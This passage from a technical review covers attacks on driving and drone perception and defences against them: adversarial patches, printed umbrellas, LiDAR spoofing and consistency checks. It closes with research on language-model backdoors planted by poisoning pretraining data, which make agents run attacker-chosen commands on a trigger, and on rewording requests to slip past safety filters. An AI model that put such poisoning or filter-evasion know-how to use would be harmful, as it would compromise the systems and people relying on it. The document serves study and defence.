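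The result of 0.95 is also probably not the worst that an attacker can achieve. The attack rewarded similarity between the models' raw proposals, before they discard duplicates, whereas the check compares the final lists of objects. Chen and colleagues think the attack loss, the quantity that the attacker's program tries to minimise, could be improved. Their attack also tried to cause as many errors as possible. Their experiments did not cover an attacker who wants both models to make the same single mistake, which would be easier to keep consistent.

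### Whether an object moves like its class

Video offers evidence that a single picture lacks. A car that the detector labels as a person will usually still move like a car. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, built PercepGuard on this idea. It works as follows:

1. The car's tracking software follows an object from frame to frame and records a box for each frame, described by the position of its centre, its height and its width.
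2. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, guesses the object's class from the boxes alone. It never receives the pixels.
3. If its guess differs from the detector's class after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

Five frames were enough for a reliable guess. Man and colleagues put this at 0.17 seconds for a camera recording 30 frames per second, but their test videos ran at five frames per second. The five boxes therefore covered most of a second, and objects move much further in that time. The false alarm rate was 5% on real driving videos and 8% in a driving simulator.

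In the main test, the researchers tried to make the detector label a car as a person by adding a patch to the image. A patch of 60 by 60 pixels, about 2% of the image, succeeded on 93% of cars, and PercepGuard caught every case. An adaptive attacker also had to fool the recurrent network, mostly by changing the bounding box from wide to tall. PercepGuard then caught 85.7% of the mislabeled cars.

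The adaptive attack exploits a gap in the evidence. When two cars drive one behind the other at 30 mph, the leading car hardly moves in the camera picture. If its box becomes tall and thin, it looks like a pedestrian in front of a car that has stopped. The boxes cannot distinguish these situations, but the following car's own speed can, since no pedestrian keeps ahead of a car at 30 mph. Man and colleagues therefore trained a second version that also used the car's own speed and the other object's relative speed, measured by LiDAR or radar. (LiDAR measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points in three dimensions.)

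| Evidence used | What the adaptive attacker can alter | Share of misread cars caught |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | 85.7% |
| Boxes | Any part of the picture except the sky | 42.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Patch of 60 by 60 pixels | 99.4% |
| Boxes and speeds | Any part of the picture except the sky | 96.9% |
| Boxes and speeds | Patch and LiDAR | 97.9% |
| Boxes and speeds | Patch and speed sensor | 85.3% |
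| Boxes and speeds | Patch, LiDAR and speed sensor | 72.7% |

The boxes-only tests used real videos and the others used the simulator, so the gain from 85.7% to 99.4% may not come entirely from the speed data. The lower rows are a fairer comparison because they all come from the simulator. Tampering with LiDAR hardly helps the attacker, since the boxes already reveal relative speed by growing as the object gets closer. The car's own speed is the more valuable evidence and is also harder to attack. According to Man and colleagues, someone would have to get within a few centimetres of the vehicle to interfere with its speed sensor.

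The researchers also mounted a 40-inch screen on the back of a vehicle, or used a projector in other trials, and followed with a camera. PercepGuard caught 43 of the 45 attacks. Both failures happened at about 2 mph, when a car moves at a pedestrian's pace. The researchers estimated that the larger patch would require a 120-inch outdoor screen costing perhaps $40,000. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) describes another test, with 147 sequences in which cars were meant to pass as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, which is respectable but well below the original results.

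### An umbrella that keeps the right proportions

A large surface for displaying an attack pattern can cost much less than $40,000. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) used umbrellas from an online printing service to attack drones that follow a person. Such a drone maintains its distance by keeping the tracking model's box around the person at a constant size. The pattern on the umbrella makes the model draw a smaller box inside it, so the drone reacts as if the person had moved away and flies closer. If the box shrinks to half its height, the drone has to halve its distance to restore the original size. It may crash or come close enough for someone to catch it with a net.

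A basic version of the attack produced odd boxes, and PercepGuard detected the attack in 60.7% of cases. Xie and colleagues then required the box to keep a person's proportions and to shrink gradually. Detection fell to 2.8%, with false alarms at 0.7%. The extra requirement only slightly lowered the attack's success score against one tracker, from 78.7% to 76.8%, and the score against another tracker rose.

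Xie and colleagues compare the 2.8% with the 99% that PercepGuard's designers reported. That comparison overstates the fall, because the 99% comes from cars in traffic. The drop from 60.7% to 2.8% was measured on the same videos and is convincing enough. Xie and colleagues tested a version that used only boxes, with no speed data, against an attack it was not designed to detect. PercepGuard looks for objects with the wrong class, but the person under the umbrella is correctly classed as a person and only the size of the box is false.

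Two other defences did little better. VOGUES checks whether a person's body parts are in plausible positions and move realistically. Its designers, Muller, Man and colleagues, reported in *VOGUES* (2024) that an adaptive attacker would need alterations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on tracking. A reconstruction by Xie and colleagues flagged 88.8% of basic umbrella attacks and 52.4% of the consistent ones. But it also flagged 66.3% of cases in which someone opened an ordinary umbrella, so any setting that allowed for ordinary umbrellas would be of little use against this attack. VisionGuard, which looks for abrupt changes in the vehicle's own motion, missed the attack at every threshold tested in a small simulation, because the drone moved smoothly, as it would if the person were walking away.

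All these evasion tests were digital. The researchers drew real drones closer with printed umbrellas, including three commercial models, but the commercial trials did not test the design that evades consistency checks. Nobody has yet shown that a printed pattern can keep the right proportions in wind and changing light well enough to evade PercepGuard in flight. In earlier road tests by Man and colleagues, adaptive patches produced less steady boxes than in simulation, and PercepGuard detected all of them.

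### Objects that LiDAR puts in the wrong place or invents

Printed patterns do not affect LiDAR, but it can be deceived in other ways. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, placed two pieces of cardboard beside a parked car. The extra laser reflections shifted and turned the box that an approaching vehicle's software drew around the car. The software predicted that the parked car was about to pull out, and planned to brake or swerve. On recorded driving scenes, the attack made the target car's predicted path cross the approaching vehicle's path in up to 63% of cases.

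PercepGuard flagged four of 400 attacked scenes. The boxes had moved by no more than about a metre, and the object still looked and moved roughly like a car, so there was no contradiction with its class. A much simpler check on the car's heading flagged 178 of them, or 44.5%. It uses the largest turn that a car can physically make between two frames:

Δh_max = v · Δt · tan(θ_max) / L

Here v is the car's speed, Δt the time between frames, θ_max the sharpest steering angle and L the distance between the axles. Lou and colleagues set θ_max to 1 radian and L to 2.5 metres. A car moving at 5 metres per second can then turn by at most 0.31 radians (18 degrees) in a tenth of a second, and a stationary car cannot turn at all. Under attack, the parked car's heading sometimes reversed from one frame to the next. If at least two frames break the limit, the check raises an alarm and replaces the impossible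 positions with ones calculated from earlier frames. This lowered the share of scenes with crossing paths from 40% to 25%.

The heading check did better because it tests the quantity that the attack disturbs. It was also designed by people who had just studied that attack, and an attacker who knew about it could look for cardboard positions that turn the box more gently. Lou and colleagues did not report trying this. (Engineers can state limits of this kind as explicit logical rules and use them to correct the answer.)

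An attacker can also create an object from nothing by firing laser pulses at the sensor. The check that You, Hau and Demetriou (2021) propose in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* relies on the fact that real cars do not suddenly appear eight metres ahead. It has three steps:

1. One model uses the previous 20 frames to predict a map of the current scene from above. It divides the map into small cells and labels each as vehicle, bicycle, pedestrian, other object or background. Meanwhile an ordinary detector finds objects in the current frame.
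2. The program flattens the detector's three-dimensional boxes and lays them over the map.
3. It finds the commonest label among the cells inside each box. If the detector reports a car where most cells predict background, the program raises an alarm.

You et al. inserted a false object into each of 362 frames, and their check caught more than 98% of the false cars. It ran 41 times a second, fast enough for a moving vehicle. It looks less suitable for pedestrians. On clean data, more than 80% of the cells inside vehicle boxes carried the right label, but just over half did for pedestrians, which is close to the point at which a real person would set off the alarm. Like a false object, a child who steps out from behind a van does not appear in earlier frames, and it would be dangerous for a car to dismiss the child as false.

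The tests inserted each false object into a single frame, after clean frames. If an attacker can keep the object in place over several frames, the prediction may start to include it. You et al. cite work showing that attackers can track a moving vehicle and keep firing pulses at its sensor. Wang et al. found a similar weakness in commercial cars' memory for road signs.

### Reports from other vehicles

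Some planned driving systems share what they detect, so that a car can learn from another about a pedestrian it cannot see. The second car's data can also be used to check the first's, because an attacker beside the road may not be able to reach the second car's sensors. However, the second car may deliberately send false data.

*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a defense in which vehicles exchange maps of occupied and free areas. If one car reports an obstacle where another has measured empty road, the maps conflict. The paper reports that checking for these conflicts is a useful filter before the system merges the maps, but cannot by itself stop an adaptive attacker. An attacker can also create conflicts on purpose, so that the merged map covers less of the road and later checks miss more. Those conflicts still show that someone is lying, which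 helps a system that tracks each sender's reliability.

Bayesian trust estimates keep such a record as a probability. Suppose, for illustration, that honest cars conflict with their neighbours in 5% of reports and dishonest cars in 50%, and that 1% of cars are dishonest. Each conflict multiplies the odds that a car is dishonest by 10, so the probability rises to 9% after one conflict, 50% after two and 91% after three. Each report that agrees multiplies the odds by 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53, so four agreeing reports more than cancel one conflict. An attacker could therefore build up trust with true reports before sending a single false one at the right moment.

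*Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) presents a selective Bayesian trust estimator to defend against isolated lies of this kind. In the experiments, attackers removed real objects from the shared data or inserted false ones for 5 to 20 frames. The results also showed that an earlier defence, ROBOSAC, was weak when the inconsistency affected only a small area, and that another, LUCIA, did better against one of the attacks than against two others.

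Small falsifications in shared data can be enough to affect how a vehicle drives. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (2026), attackers who could only query the system falsified shared data so that another vehicle's predicted path was off by two to three metres on average. In 19 to 28% of cases, the predicted path came within three metres of the victim, close enough to trigger emergency braking. A defence called PoseGuard detected far more of these attacks than the alternatives, though that result comes from the study that introduced the attack.

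### Which check to use with which sensors

For a vehicle with one camera, the first thing to add is its own speed, which cars and drones already measure and which someone who prints a sticker or an umbrella cannot change. A motion check that includes speed suits objects that move differently, such as cars and pedestrians, but it cannot tell a Stop sign from a Speed Limit 45 sign, because all road signs stand still. Signs can be checked against the surrounding scene or a stored map. The map is better where one exists, since noise in the camera picture cannot alter it. Comparing the outputs of two models takes little extra computation if the vehicle already runs both. This comparison is best at catching attacks that disrupt the whole picture. It would be more useful against stickers if it also compared the labels of critical objects one by one, rather than only averaging over the street scene.

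A second camera helps less than one might expect against a doctored sign, because both cameras photograph the same stickers. The stickers on the stop sign worked from every position that Eykholt and colleagues tried, so the two views may well agree on the wrong answer. Comparing cameras is worthwhile against attacks on the camera itself, such as a light shone into one lens. However, Man and colleagues note that an earlier defence of this type, designed to detect when someone has disabled a camera, remains open to other attacks on cameras. Similarly, a second vehicle's view is good evidence about whether an object exists, but much weaker evidence about the meaning of a doctored sign.

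Sensors that work on different physical principles are harder to fool at the same time. A printed pattern does not fool LiDAR, and cardboard placed to confuse LiDAR should not much change what a camera records. LiDAR can therefore confirm an object's presence, size and movement, and these measurements can be checked against physical limits such as the limit on turning, but only a camera can read the sign.

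Each added sensor is also another input that an attacker could falsify. PercepGuard with speed data caught 72.7% of attacks when the attacker controlled the camera, LiDAR and speed sensor together, compared with the 85.7% that the boxes-only version caught on real videos. Before adding a sensor to the check, a designer should find out whether the expected attacker could control it at the same time as the camera.

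## Using context as logical rules that correct a prediction

A consistency check can raise an alarm without supplying the right answer, as in Chen and colleagues' road trial. If engineers write the context as rules, such as "a stop sign is an octagon", a program can weigh them against the model's answer and replace the answer if it fits them badly. These rules come from people who know the subject, whereas SCEME learns its scene context from photographs.

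### Two kinds of rule

Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, built a system of this kind for road signs, called KEMLP. A main model classifies the sign, auxiliary detectors each report whether one feature is present, and rules connect the features to the classes. If A is the statement "this is a stop sign" and B is a statement about a feature, a rule takes one of two forms:

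- A permissive rule has the form "B implies A", as in "if the text reads STOP, this is a stop sign". Finding the text counts in favour of a stop sign. Not finding it counts for nothing, since dirt or a branch may cover the word.
- A preventive rule has the form "A implies B", as in "if this is a stop sign, it is an octagon". A missing octagon counts against a stop sign, while finding one leaves the question open.

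Detectors make mistakes, so KEMLP gives each rule a weight instead of treating it as certain. For each possible answer o, which is 1 for a stop sign and 0 for anything else, it adds up the weights of everything that agrees with that answer:

score(o) = b_o + w_main · [o = main model's answer] + Σ wᵢ · [Bᵢ implies o] + Σ wⱼ · [o implies Bⱼ]

P(stop sign) = e^score(1) / (e^score(0) + e^score(1))

Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. The bias b_o can favour one answer from the start. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false, so each rule penalises only that combination.

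Suppose the bias is zero, the main model has weight 2, the two rules above have weight 3 each, and the camera is pointed at a real stop sign. The three numbers in each sum come from the main model, the text rule and the octagon rule.

| What the attacker fools | Score for "stop sign" | Score for "something else" | Probability of a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 0 + 0 + 3 = 3 | 0.99 |
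| Main model | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 0.73 |
| Main model and text detector | 0 + 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 | 0.12 |
| Main model and octagon detector | 0 + 3 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 0 + 3 = 5 | 0.12 |

If the attacker fools only the main model, the text detector still reads the word STOP. The answer "something else" then breaks the text rule and loses 3 points, which outweighs the main model's 2. If the attacker also fools the text detector, neither answer breaks a rule, so the main model's mistake determines the result. The octagon is still there, but it doesn't correct the mistake because the octagon rule doesn't require every octagon to be a stop sign.

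The octagon rule matters in the opposite case, when the main model mistakes a speed limit sign for a stop sign. If the detectors correctly find neither the text nor an octagon, the scores are 5 for a stop sign and 6 for something else, so the probability of a stop sign is 0.27.

KEMLP learns its weights from labelled examples. Gürel and colleagues found that ordinary training gives the main model nearly all the weight, because it is almost perfect on clean pictures, so the rules never overrule it. They therefore flipped the main model's answer at random in a share of the training examples. That share represents how often the defender expects an attack.

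### Why the detectors must not fail together

Gürel and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, adding mediocre detectors makes the combined answer very reliable. In the simplest case there are n permissive and n preventive detectors, all equally good and all unaffected by the attack. The main model is right on every clean input and wrong on every attacked one, so it gets no weight and the detectors decide by majority vote. Let α be the chance that a detector gives its signal when it should, and ε the chance that it does so when it should not. (The signal is finding the text, for example, or failing to find an octagon.) Their bound is

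accuracy ≥ 1 − exp(−2n(α − ε)²)

With n = 5, α = 0.8 and ε = 0.2, the exponent is −2 · 5 · 0.36 = −3.6, and the bound is 0.973. Here n is the number of detectors of each type, so this takes ten detectors in all.

The formula somewhat overstates the guarantee because its proof applies a standard inequality as if only n detectors could vary, although all 2n do. Correcting this replaces 2n with n in the exponent and lowers the guarantee to 0.835. The practical conclusion still holds, because the exact chance that at least six of the ten detectors are right is 0.967, and the chance of a tie is a further 0.026.

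All of these figures assume that the detectors err independently: given the true class and whether the input has been attacked, one detector's mistake doesn't change the probability that another is mistaken. An attacker has good reason to look for a single alteration that fools several detectors, which would break this assumption. Suppose an attack fools all ten at once in 10% of cases, and they err independently in the rest, with each still right 80% of the time overall. The accuracy of the vote drops to about 0.90, and adding more detectors that are fooled in the same cases cannot raise it above that.

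KEMLP's detectors shared some weaknesses. GrabCut, a conventional image-processing program, separates the sign from the background and passes only the border to the networks that recognise shapes and colours. An edge-finding program prepares the sign's contents for the other networks. Of the 12 types of German sign in the main tests, only the stop sign is an octagon, so Gürel and colleagues used the octagon in both rules for stop signs and did not use the text. They trained a separate network for each rule, but both networks examined the same border, so anything that made GrabCut lose the outline could mislead both.

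The speed limit signs depended even more on a single detector, because one network read the digits on the signs for 20, 50 and 120. All three signs have the same border, so an attack that turns 50 into 120 does not break the border rule.

### The road-sign results

The complete system had 19 models and 24 rules, with one permissive rule and one preventive rule for each type of sign. Gürel and colleagues tested it on 3,888 pictures. They also tested it separately on 40 pictures of American stop signs, to which they digitally added the stickers that Eykholt and colleagues had designed.

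| Test | Main model alone | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| 40 stop signs with stickers | 5% correct | 87.5% |
| 3,888 signs, unaltered | 99.4% | 98.3% |
| The same, pixel values changed by up to 4 steps | 67.3% | 85.4% |
| Up to 8 steps | 43.1% | 71.8% |
| Up to 16 steps | 13.5% | 48.9% |
| Up to 32 steps | 3.6% | 26.1% |

These are large gains for a small loss on clean pictures. The sticker result is 35 signs out of 40, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 73% and 96%. The rules helped because the border detectors discard the face of the sign, where the stickers are.

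Adversarial training achieves some of the same gains without rules. A main model trained on changes of up to 8 steps also scored 71.8% against attacks of that size, though its accuracy on clean pictures was only 93.7%. Adding rules raised these figures to 81.6% and 96.8%. Against the stickers, a model trained on pictures with small patches covering part of the sign got 90% right by itself and 100% with rules. The strongest case for rules is that the same set helped against attacks the model hadn't been trained to resist, including artificial fog and snow designed to mislead it. With the lighter fog, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 77.0%.

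However, the white-box attacks targeted only the main model. The usual attack program calculates how each pixel affects the output, which it cannot do through GrabCut. Gürel and colleagues therefore altered pictures to fool the main model, then checked whether the whole system still gave the right answer. An attacker who knew the rules would target the detectors too. Gürel and colleagues came closer to testing this with a black-box attack on a substitute for the whole system. They report gains there as well, but a substitute may not have the same weak points as the original. The table's figures are therefore best read as results against an attacker who does not know about the rules.

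Gürel and colleagues tried 11 values for the share of simulated attacks in training and reported the best for each table, which was 0.4 for the stickers and 0.8 for the white-box pixel changes. A defender has to choose the share before knowing which attack will come, so these figures also benefit from hindsight. Rules still improved accuracy with the share fixed at 0.5.

### Carrying proved intervals through the rules

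Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*, showed how to prove that no alteration of a given size can change the corrected answer. Their certified sensing-reasoning pipeline works in three steps:

1. For each detector, the program establishes an interval that its output probability cannot leave, for example by a form of randomised smoothing.
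2. It carries these intervals through the rules to obtain an interval for the final probability.
3. If the whole final interval lies above 0.5, or the whole of it below, the answer cannot change and the program issues a certificate.

The rules here work on the detectors' probabilities instead of their yes-or-no answers. Take one stop sign detector with output p, one octagon detector with output q, and the rule "a stop sign is an octagon" with weight w. There are four combinations of stop sign or not and octagon or not. The program multiplies the probabilities for each combination, and multiplies the result by e^w if the combination obeys the rule. Only a stop sign that is not an octagon breaks it. The corrected probability of a stop sign is the share that the two stop-sign combinations have in the total:

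P = p · g / (p · g + (1 − p) · e^w), where g = q · e^w + 1 − q

Suppose the sign is really a speed limit sign and w is 3. A proof shows that the attacker can move p between 0.05 and 0.80, and q between 0.01 and 0.10. The stop sign detector alone gets no certificate, because its interval crosses 0.5. But P rises with both p and q, so its highest value is 0.37, reached at p = 0.80 and q = 0.10, where g = 2.91. Its lowest value is 0.003. The whole interval lies below 0.5, so the system provably does not report a stop sign, even if the attacker fools the stop sign detector.

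The certificate depends on the octagon detector's output being hard to change. If the attacker could raise q above about 0.21, the final interval would cross 0.5 and the certificate would be lost. Unlike the bound for KEMLP, the calculation does not assume that the detectors make independent mistakes, because it allows all of them to take their worst values at the same time.

### Why exact intervals are hard to compute

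The worst case is obvious with one rule, but with many connected rules even the final probability is hard to compute, because in general the program has to add up a contribution from every combination of true and false statements. There are about 34 million combinations for 25 statements, and each further statement doubles the number. Yang and colleagues proved that checking robustness is at least as hard as estimating the final probability. Checking robustness is therefore #P-hard for general networks of weighted rules, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a set of logical conditions, a problem with no known fast method.

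The proof shows that anyone who could answer robustness questions quickly could also estimate the probability itself quickly. It adds an extra weight β to the answer "yes" and uses robustness questions to find how far a small change in β can move the final probability. The probability moves most when "yes" and "no" are evenly balanced, so the β at which this happens shows how unbalanced they were to begin with.

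Yang and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by accepting an interval that may be wider than necessary. The final probability is the total weight of the combinations in which the answer is "yes", divided by the total weight of all combinations. To get an upper limit, the program finds the largest possible numerator and the smallest possible denominator separately. This limit is valid but can be loose, because the two values may come from different detector outputs, which could never occur together. A penalty for the mismatch tightens the limit. Any size of penalty gives a valid limit, so the program tries many and keeps the tightest limit. It must still compute the two totals exactly, which restricts it to small or simply connected sets of rules. For some tree-shaped models, a fast method gives the exact interval.

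### What the rules added to the guarantees

Yang and colleagues tested their method on pictures of 18 kinds of primate, with one detector for each kind and seven more for groups such as monkeys and great apes. One type of rule assigned each kind to its group, so that every gorilla is also a great ape. The other type ruled out combinations, such as an animal being both a monkey and a lemur. The table gives the share of cases that were both correct and certified at the middle of three noise levels.

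| Share of detectors attacked | Changes up to 0.25: with rules | Single model | Changes up to 0.50: with rules | Single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 53% | 76% | 20% |
| 20% | 76% | 53% | 60% | 20% |
| 30% | 72% | 53% | 53% | 20% |
| 50% | 60% | 52% | 34% | 20% |

The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a change of size 0.25 spread evenly over a 64 by 64 colour picture alters each value by slightly more than half a step on the usual 255-step scale.

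The first column matters most when judging these results. Yang and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter the input to only some detectors, and the advantage of the rules shrinks quickly as the share of affected detectors grows. In a car with one camera, every detector receives the same altered picture, so the realistic share is 100%, which the primate tests did not cover. Smaller shares are realistic for systems whose detectors use separate sensors or data sources.

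The rules also produced certificates for wrong answers. With 10% of detectors attacked and changes of up to 0.25, 95% of cases received a certificate but only 85% were also correct. In about one case in ten, the system's answer was provably consistent but wrong. The single model had no such cases at that setting. The rules also cannot expose some attacks. If an attacker makes a gorilla look like an orangutan, the group detector's output is consistent with the wrong answer because both animals are great apes.

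In a second experiment, the attacker could affect all three models, which extracted a company's share price, the percentage change and the direction of the change from news articles. The rules required the three outputs to agree arithmetically. When the attack could lower each model's confidence by up to 0.5, 100% of answers were correct and certified with the rules, compared with 94.7% without them. At 0.9, the figures were 58.8% and 38.4%. The rules may have helped even though the attacker could affect every model because arithmetic is a much stricter rule than membership of a group. But Yang and colleagues changed the confidence values directly, not the articles, so these figures do not show how much text an attacker would have to alter.

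### Larger sets of rules and newer guarantees

Exact calculation requires a lot of computation, and later systems deal with this in different ways. In *CARE*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) trained a neural network to approximate the result of applying the rules, so that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of rules. The guarantee still holds despite the approximation, because they used randomised smoothing to certify the whole system, including the approximating network, as a single classifier.

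Their security test used PDF malware. The rules linked the verdict to structural features common in malicious files, such as an action that runs when the file opens, and to features common in harmless ones. When the attacker could change up to seven features, certified accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 22.6% for the best earlier method. As in the earlier PDF experiments, the number of changed features is a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Rules that count easily added features as evidence that a file is harmless are less trustworthy than rules based on what malware needs in order to work. The gain was smaller on road signs, where certified accuracy was 84.4% with the rules and 83.3% with the best earlier method.

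Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024), in *COLEP*, kept the calculation exact by arranging it as a circuit of additions and multiplications that gives the final probability in one pass. They also derived a formula that turns the detectors' intervals into an interval for the final probability. One of their examples shows how much the weights matter. An attack makes the model assign a probability of 0.9 to "stop sign" when shown a speed limit sign, while the octagon detector correctly outputs 0. With the weight of 1.5 used in their experiments, the rule that stop signs are octagonal lowers the probability only to 0.67 on its own. The weight would have to be above about 2.2 to bring the probability below 0.5.

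COLEP returns a set of possible labels rather than a single answer. It uses a threshold chosen on labelled examples so that the set contains the right label for at least 90% of new inputs. It can also widen the sets so that this average still holds when an attacker makes changes up to a stated size. Kang and colleagues tested this guarantee with an adaptive attack on the complete system. Gürel and colleagues had been unable to run such an attack in white-box form. Under attack, more than 90% of COLEP's sets contained the right label, while the figure for ordinary sets of this kind fell below 90%. If the set is "stop or yield", the car must still decide between them, though slowing down is right for both signs.

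*A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification* (Manginas, Manginas and colleagues, 2025) first proves that finding exact limits through the rules is NP^#P-hard, which roughly means that a program must search through many settings of the detectors and solve a counting problem for each. The paper then joins the networks and the rules into a single model that existing verifiers can handle. This method is fast but gives looser limits. In one comparison, on a task that adds up five handwritten digits, it proved 76.7% of cases robust, against 78.3% for a method that carried the limits through the rules exactly.

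Their driving example used two networks that received the same dashcam picture. One detected red lights and cars in front, and the other chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rules said that a red light or a car in front implies braking, and that the car must do exactly one of the two. Together they reduce to a short formula for the probability that the system obeys them:

P = (1 − P(car in front)) · (1 − P(red light)) · P(accelerate) + P(brake)

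If the networks give 0.8 for a car in front, 0.6 for a red light, 0.3 for accelerating and 0.7 for braking, P is 0.2 · 0.4 · 0.3 + 0.7 = 0.724. A picture counts as robust if no permitted change lowers P to 0.5 or below.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Share of pictures proved robust |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.8% |
| 0.0001 | 82.6% |
| 0.0005 | 6.2% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Each proof took less than a tenth of a second, which is impressive for images of 240 by 320 pixels. But if brightness runs from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.001 is only about a quarter of one of the 255 brightness steps in a digital image. In the last row, the verifier could prove nothing, but this doesn't mean that attacks would succeed. Manginas and colleagues did not train their networks for certification, and they expect much better results from networks that are trained for it.

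The property is also limited because it applies only to red lights that the system has detected. If an altered picture hides a red light from the first network and makes the second accelerate, the formula still gives P = 1. The proof guarantees only that the two networks' outputs are consistent, and both outputs can be wrong because they depend on the same picture.

*R²-Guard* (2024) applies weighted rules to a safety filter for language models. In this filter, detectors for categories such as self-harm and sexual content feed into a final judgement of "unsafe". An attacker who rewords a request to get past one detector may still trigger another, unless the new wording fools both.

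## Tracing training data to its source and limiting the harm of poisoned data

A consistency check can catch a backdoor only after someone has triggered it. Defenders can also act earlier, either by using records of where each training point came from to find and remove poisoned points, or by building the model so that a limited amount of poisoned data provably cannot change a given answer.

### Dropping the sources that make a model worse

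In *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues assume that every training point comes with a provenance record, which states its origin and history. The record might name the device that took a measurement, its firmware version or the user account. An attacker can invent the data but cannot forge the record. If the defender also has a small set of trusted points, the filter works as follows:

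1. Choose a part of the record along which poison is likely to cluster, such as the device, and group the untrusted points by it.
2. Train one model on all the groups and a second on all but one of them.
3. Compare the two models' accuracy on the trusted points.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, drop the group permanently. Then test the next group.

Grouping training data by source makes poisoned data easier to detect. One poisoned point in a thousand rarely changes accuracy enough to notice, but a hundred from the same device may. Testing groups also takes less computation than an earlier method called RONI, which retrains the model at least once for every point.

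The IBM researchers simulated networks of devices in which all the data from compromised devices was poisoned and the rest was clean. With ten uncompromised and two compromised devices, the first attack lowered an undefended model's accuracy by about 20 percentage points. The filter needed at least 120 trusted data points to do better than no defence, and about 280 to come close to a model trained only on clean data. Against a different attack, on handwritten digits, 90 trusted data points were enough to help a great deal.

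The next table shows average accuracy under the first attack when each device supplied 50 points. There are two classes, so guessing gets 50%.

| Compromised devices | Honest data only | No defence | Filter by device | RONI, point by point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.1% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% |
| 20% | 93.0% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 65.9% |
| 30% | 92.6% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% |
| 50% | 92.5% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
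| 70% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 50.0% |

In the first row the filter did more harm than good, probably because it drops a group for any improvement in accuracy. One more correct answer on the 120 trusted points is enough for it to drop an honest device's data. A defender could require a larger improvement, but the filter would then miss weaker poison. These averages are probably noisy, since the 83.3% with half the devices compromised is higher than the results at 20% and 30%. In the main experiment, with 100 points per device, the filter gave no benefit once half the devices were compromised, because both of the models it compares then learn largely from poisoned data.

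### Doing without trusted data

Checking data by hand can cost too much, so Baracaldo and colleagues also describe a version that needs no trusted points. It puts a random half of each group into a training set and the other half into an evaluation set. When it tests a group, it removes that group from both sets.

The paper's small simulation shows why it matters to remove a source's points from the evaluation set as well as the training set. It mixed 200 honest points with 30 poisoned ones, which moved the model's dividing line between the classes from near 0, where it belonged, to 2.84. Removing the poisoned points from the training set moved the line back to −0.20. But the poisoned points still in the evaluation set now counted as errors, so measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% and the filter would have accepted the source. When those points were removed too, accuracy rose to 93% and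 the filter caught the source. Only the provenance record links a source's training points to its evaluation points. This simulation, which had a single bad source, is the paper's only test of the method.

### Where filtering by source fails

The filter tests one source at a time and assumes that sources act independently. If two compromised devices send the same mislabelled points, removing either one leaves the other's copies in place. Accuracy hardly changes, so the filter may keep both devices. Baracaldo and colleagues leave collusion to future work. They also test only devices whose points are all good or all bad, which avoids the harder case of a source that sends 95 good points for every five bad ones. Removing such a source may lower accuracy overall.

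Training data can also be poisoned even when its provenance record is accurate. Large image collections are often lists of web addresses, and an attacker who takes over a listed address can change the picture there without changing the address. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), an attacker could poison 0.01% of a collection of 400 million images, or about 40,000 images, this way for about $60. The Microsoft paper *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* proposes cryptographic protection for training data, which makes records hard to forge and tampering easy to detect but does not establish whether the source was honest.

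Backdoors are a more basic problem, because the filter looks for a loss of accuracy on a trusted set, and a good backdoor causes none unless that set contains the trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in language models during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, which uses text from the public web. Later training on clean data turned the models into agents that operate a computer. When the trigger appeared, the agent could run a command of the attacker's choosing. With poison making up 0.1% of the pretraining text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did so at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts (only 10.5% with a second kind of trigger). The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1%. Yet the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, against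 58.3% for a clean one.

A very small amount of poisoned data can compromise a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. It was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest model but was no better protected. Further training on clean text, however, slowly weakened a similar backdoor.

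The figure of 250 documents may not hold for every kind of backdoor, since it is easy to teach a model to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of their training data, or about 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read), some 240 times as many as in the 250 documents. But their largest model still ran the command on some prompts when they poisoned only 0.0005%, roughly the same amount as in the gibberish experiment.

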